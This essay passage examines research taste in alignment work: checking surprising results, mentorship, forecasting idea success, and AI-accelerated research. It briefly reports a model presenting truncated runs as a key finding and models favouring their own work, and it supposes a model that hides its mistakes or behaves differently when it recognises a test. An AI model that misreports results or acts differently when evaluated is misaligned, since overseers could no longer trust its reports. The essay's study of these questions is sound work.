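None of these studies followed people who had stopped red-teaming, so it is unknown how quickly the skill fades. Researchers could find out by asking former red-teamers to test two models, one they used to work on and one released since they left. Poor results on the old model would suggest they had forgotten something. If they did well on the old model but badly on the new one, their knowledge would probably be out of date. The developer would need to have kept the old model running.

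## Experimental judgment: choosing questions and knowing when a result is real

Interpretability researchers and red-teamers both have to judge whether an odd result comes from the model or from a fault in the experiment, and whether it is worth another month's work. Researchers usually call this general skill research taste. Nanda uses the term for every open-ended decision in a project, from choosing the problem to noticing which anomalies deserve a second look.

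### One surprising result

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set too low a limit on how much text each could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

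An alignment researcher could make the same mistake. In an invented example, a researcher asks a model 300 questions about mistakes it made in earlier work and 300 neutral questions about the same work. The model doesn't answer 66 of the questions about its mistakes (22%) and 15 of the neutral ones (5%). That gap is far too large to be chance, and it looks as if the model is hiding its mistakes.

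An experienced researcher would check some duller explanations first:

- The model ran out of room. Questions about mistakes may need longer reasoning, so more of the answers hit the limit. The researcher can raise the limit and run the test again.
- The scoring program missed some answers. Perhaps the model apologised first and the program read only the first line. Reading twenty of the "missing" answers would probably reveal this.
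- The two sets of questions differ in some other way. If the questions about mistakes are vaguer, the researcher can make the neutral ones equally vague.
- The model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it. This is the hardest explanation to rule out.

If the gap disappears when the limit goes up, the researcher should drop the claim and probably the project. If an eight-point gap remains after all the quick checks, it is worth another week of work.

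How far each check should change the researcher's mind depends on how often such surprises turn out to be real. Suppose one in ten is real, a real effect survives a check 90% of the time, and an artefact survives it 20% of the time. After one successful check, the chance that the effect is real is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

The probability that the surprising result is real rises to about 69% after a second independent check and 91% after a third. A newcomer who assumes that half of all surprises are real would put it at 82% after one check, and might start writing the paper then.

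Anyone can learn this formula from a textbook, but the textbook does not contain the numbers to put into it. A researcher has to estimate them from experience of how often similar results have turned out to be wrong, and why.

### How long researchers think it takes to learn

Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network on very little data. Researchers may find out within days whether they designed an experiment well, but they can wait months to learn whether the idea behind it was any good. Someone who finishes two projects a year has only ten such results after five years. Nanda calls a mentor's advice "supervised data" because the learner gets an answer immediately instead of waiting for a project to fail. He suggests guessing what the mentor will say before asking and, if the guess is wrong, working out why.

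Nanda also warns that taste often transfers poorly from other fields and that people can bring unhelpful habits from them. If he is right, successors could borrow less from neighbouring fields than MacKenzie and Spinardi expected later bomb-builders to borrow.

Ethan Perez, who studies alignment by experimenting on language models, is more optimistic about the time needed. In *Tips for empirical alignment research*, he roughly weights the qualities he looks for in collaborators, giving 45% to implementing ideas quickly, 25% to getting them to work, 20% to choosing the project's direction, and the rest to communication and other qualities. He thinks most people could become good or great at these things with 6 to 18 months of trying, although he had only recently met some of his own criteria after five years of research. His list does not cover interpretability.

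Much of his advice is specific enough for a stranger to follow. He recommends trying an idea by sending a model 10 to 100 messages before training anything. He says experiments that people run often should take no more than about 16 hours, so that they can finish overnight. He also suggests testing on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of a full dataset. With 300 examples, a measured rate of 22% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is small enough to notice a gap like the one in the invented case.

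Perez gives much less guidance on choosing a question. He says his practical tips do not cover how to select projects. By his criteria, a good researcher can work out which directions are important, but he does not explain how. He does not claim to have especially strong intuitions about alignment himself.

MATS, the programme where Nanda mentors, has twice interviewed people about the skills AI safety organisations need. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They sorted people into three loose types, but noted that experienced researchers often do not fit neatly into one.

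| Type | Main strength | How people develop it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs many experiments and learns quickly from the results | Technical work in another field, then many experiments on alignment | Often useful early, but a recruit from outside may first need six months or more of study |
| Connector | Links theory to experiments and starts new lines of research | Wide reading and regular arguments with other researchers | Often a long time before doing useful work |
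| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and communicates well | Ordinary work experience and some knowledge of the field | Organisations often hire people with little experience of AI safety |

Choosing original questions is mainly a Connector's skill, though Iterators can develop taste too. Interviewees said Connectors are very hard to identify in advance. The most widely accepted method was to have several experts talk with the person, usually over weeks. The research phase at MATS lasted only ten weeks, while the skills usually take years to develop, so the programme preferred applicants whose skills were already mostly developed.

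MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Its report described research taste as perhaps the most "essential and elusive" skill to cultivate. Employers said a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

These estimates are compatible if people need about a year to learn to run experiments and several years to learn to choose them. Weapons designers thought full training took perhaps ten years. Alignment research on large language models is so recent that few people have done it for that long, so nobody can say much about what a second five years of practice would add.

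MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that weapons designers had reasons to emphasise their own judgement. Senior researchers have similar reasons, since they become more valuable if employers believe that taste is rare. MATS runs a mentoring programme, and its second report, which describes the study as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative one, ends by asking for donations. But Nanda and Perez both say that people can learn most of the skill with practice, which does not make their own abilities look rarer, though it may attract the students and collaborators they want. The interviews are good evidence that employers believe in research taste, but weaker evidence that the people they hire have it.

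### Predicting which idea will work

Researchers with good taste should be able to tell promising ideas from bad ones before anybody tries them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* by taking pairs of ideas from published research and asking which would score better on benchmarks. They compared 25 human experts with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on earlier results and given a tool for searching papers. On research about language, the model chose correctly 64.4% of the time and the experts 48.9%, which is close to chance.

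This result counts against the view that experienced researchers can recognise a good idea from its description. But the test was harder than the choices they usually make. The ideas came from published papers, so other researchers had already thought them worth trying, and many of the obviously bad ones were missing. The experts were also judging other people's projects and could not run a quick experiment. Someone could do badly on this test and still be good at noticing, two days into their own project, that the results look wrong.

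The model's score is modest too. Over 100 pairs, it would pick the winner about 64 times, compared with 50 for random guessing. That could save a lot of work if each idea took weeks to test. Wen and colleagues checked that the model was not simply using superficial features, such as how complicated an idea sounded. It also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have read.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that small models trained on past comparisons predicted success at least as well as the leading general models. The comparisons covered only language research, and the paper does not yet have enough experiments to show how much such a model would help someone choose what to work on.

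If these results hold up, people can store part of research taste in a file. A model can learn from thousands of finished comparisons, while a person may see ten in five years. This is the shortage of data that Nanda describes. Nobody has to put the judgement into words, as long as somebody has recorded which ideas worked. But such records can disappear. The data for the 2026 paper came from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their scores, and somebody copied the data shortly before the site closed.

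Alignment research has fewer records of this kind. A ranking can show which method scores highest on a set of questions, but there is no agreed way to score a model's honesty when nobody knows what it is hiding. A model that learned from published scores would learn to predict them, including any that came from a faulty test, and GPT-6 Astra's 22% would have been recorded as a real result.

### Models that do the research themselves

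Epoch's tests cover more of the job than choosing between two ideas. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. On average, the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

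Newer models still fell short in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models reached Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of AI ability. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

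That last fault would make the others hard to fix. Someone who writes a poor first draft can improve it after seeing a better one only if they can tell it is better.

However, the result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Epoch had already removed the task of making a simple chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Anyone who drops each task once a model can do it will keep finding that models fail the remaining tasks. Epoch's staff also set the standard, and they have the same reason as weapons designers to think their work is hard to replace. But they have published examples of what went wrong, and a researcher can see that an effect caused by setting a budget too low is not a real finding without sharing Epoch's standards.

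AI seems to be speeding up research considerably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and conducted about fifteen staff interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

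These figures are uncertain. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the underlying abilities are also getting harder to measure.

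Research could speed up this much even if models lack judgement, because people probably still choose most of the questions while models do the rest of the work faster. Trying more ideas can also make up for choosing them less well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of the ideas a careful researcher tests are good, compared with 5% for a team of agents. If the researcher tests 10 ideas a month and the agents test 40, the researcher finds one good idea and the agents find two.

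Testing many ideas works if the team can recognise the good ones. Suppose a careful researcher tests 1 good idea and 9 bad ones, while the agents test 2 good ideas and 38 bad ones. If every good idea passes but so do 10% of the bad ones, the researcher ends up with 1 good idea and, on average, 0.9 bad ones, so about 53% of the apparent successes are real. The agents end up with 2 good ideas and 3.8 bad ones, so about 34% are real. A company trying to raise a score can retest the candidates on new questions and discard the bad ones. Alignment researchers often have no such test, so the bad ideas that pass leave them with safety methods that do not work.

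*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automation is most promising for alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or with formal methods, such as mathematical proof. Researchers could then use a large amount of that work to help automate the rest safely. The proposal is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which questions can be evaluated in these ways, and a test that seems to measure honesty may measure something else.

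Direct evidence about models doing alignment research is still narrow. Anthropic's auditing agents sometimes found a planted objective, but that was an early result, and models have improved a great deal since. Benchmarks have also started to include alignment. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) lists it among eleven subjects in a set of 206 tasks, an average of about 19 tasks per subject. But the task writers have already chosen the questions, so a high score would not show that a model could choose a good one.

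### Fewer places to learn

If people learn judgement mainly from mentors, a field needs enough mentors and junior jobs. In the second MATS study, employers said they had money and talented applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Many therefore hired only people who needed little supervision. This policy makes sense for one organisation, but if they all adopt it, nobody trains the people they will want to hire in five years.

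AI may make this worse. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior jobs have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August 2026, employees' interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise and implementation.

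Perez's collaborators spend most of their effort on implementation, and Iterators develop their taste by doing it. A company that gives this work to agents and hires people for their judgement is relying on other organisations to have trained them. Experienced staff can manage like this for years, so a shortage of people with good judgement would show up late. However, Anthropic is one unusual company, and its junior staff might learn faster by directing twenty experiments a week than by programming one. Anthropic's experiment with junior programmers does not settle this, because they were learning a software library rather than how to choose a question.

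The 2025 interviews give some reason for concern. Employers said that senior engineers notice and correct an agent's bad code design, while junior engineers often accept code that someone has to rewrite later. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors, the type that nobody knows how to train quickly, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments.

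### When alignment groups close

Some judgement may belong to groups. Interviewees told yams and colleagues that, to mature, Connectors need a network of people they regularly argue with, as well as study and experiments. Many of those conversations take place in communities that are hard to enter, like the closed groups of physicists that Collins and Thorne described.

Two closures in 2024 might have tested whether such a group's skill survives the end of the group. In May, ten months after announcing its superalignment team, OpenAI dissolved it when both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, soon joined Anthropic to work on similar problems, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. The University of Oxford had closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April. The institute had studied AI safety and other long-term risks since 2005, but a hiring freeze from 2020 had kept it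 from replacing people who left. One of its groups, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had become independent in 2021.

Nobody seems to have compared what the members of either group could do before and after it closed. The institute's last years resemble the early part of a hiatus, because its researchers were still working but could not recruit successors. Neither closure was a hiatus for the field, though, because people took their skills to other organisations, where they could find new colleagues to argue with and students to teach. They probably lost some of the transactional knowledge that Sims described at Los Alamos, such as whose objections to take seriously and who would spot a mistake in the statistics. A new group would have to relearn this, perhaps within a few projects.

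Closing a team could even help preserve a skill if its members spread it elsewhere. The skill is more likely to be lost if several organisations close their teams at about the same time, or if former members take jobs where they no longer do this work.

### Whether a good manual would be enough

Perez's list and Nanda's essays already describe much of this skill, so it is less mysterious than the word "taste" suggests. An organisation could require every researcher or agent to complete a checklist of ordinary explanations before reporting a surprising result. Such a checklist would probably have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistake. The organisation could add an entry each time a new kind of artefact misled someone.

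A list of mistakes can include only those that people have already recognised, and somebody still has to decide when to stop checking. The guides also refer readers to other people. Nanda calls mentors perhaps the biggest accelerator, and Perez tells researchers to ask for help quickly when they are unsure whether they are working on the right question.

Hiring practices are better evidence that something is missing from the documents. According to MATS, employers learn more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who has, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Employers have reason to get this right, because a bad hire takes up a senior researcher's time. If experts cannot tell from a paper whether its author has good judgement, successors with only an archive would find it even harder to know whose example to follow.

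Papers also leave out most of the decisions behind a project. Nanda advises researchers to write down what they expect before each experiment, and to review afterwards what they got wrong and why. A team could keep these notes for every project, including the ones it rejected or abandoned. Newcomers could then practise predicting the outcomes with the results hidden, and get hundreds of examples without waiting years for their own projects to finish. The team could also use the notes to check whether senior researchers predict better than junior ones; if they don't, the field has less tacit knowledge to lose than researchers think.

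Neither Nanda nor MATS proposes using such notes to preserve a field, and nobody has tested whether people can learn taste from them. Apprenticeship has the better record so far, but mainly because nearly everyone has learned that way. A reasonable guess is that written checks can replace much of a mentor's help in deciding whether a result is real, but much less of a mentor's help in choosing what to study.

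### The four questions

Researchers have recorded general advice, useful shortcuts and many final results, but far fewer of the ideas they rejected, the surprises that turned out to be artefacts and the reasons they stopped. Perez keeps running notes on his experiments and discusses them with colleagues, so organisations may have better records that they do not publish.

A competent outsider could follow the written advice on running quick experiments and checking for common faults. We do not know whether that person could choose a worthwhile question without a mentor, because most accounts of people's progress describe people who had one. An experiment could test this by giving all newcomers the guides but only some of them a mentor. A year later, judges who did not know who had a mentor would rate the newcomers' proposals.

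Individuals seem to hold most of the skill of running experiments, and they take it with them when they change jobs. Choosing questions depends more on a group, because people improve their ideas by defending them. The group's members don't have to share an employer, so a field could keep this skill even if many employers closed, as long as its members kept talking to one another.

We also don't know how quickly experimental judgment fades. Some of Perez's advice is already dated, since he suggests GPT-3.5 as one of the small models for quick tests, but the habit of trying the quickest test first should last much longer. Someone returning after a few years away would probably notice within days that their programming was out of date, but they might need several failed projects to notice that they had become worse at choosing what to work on.
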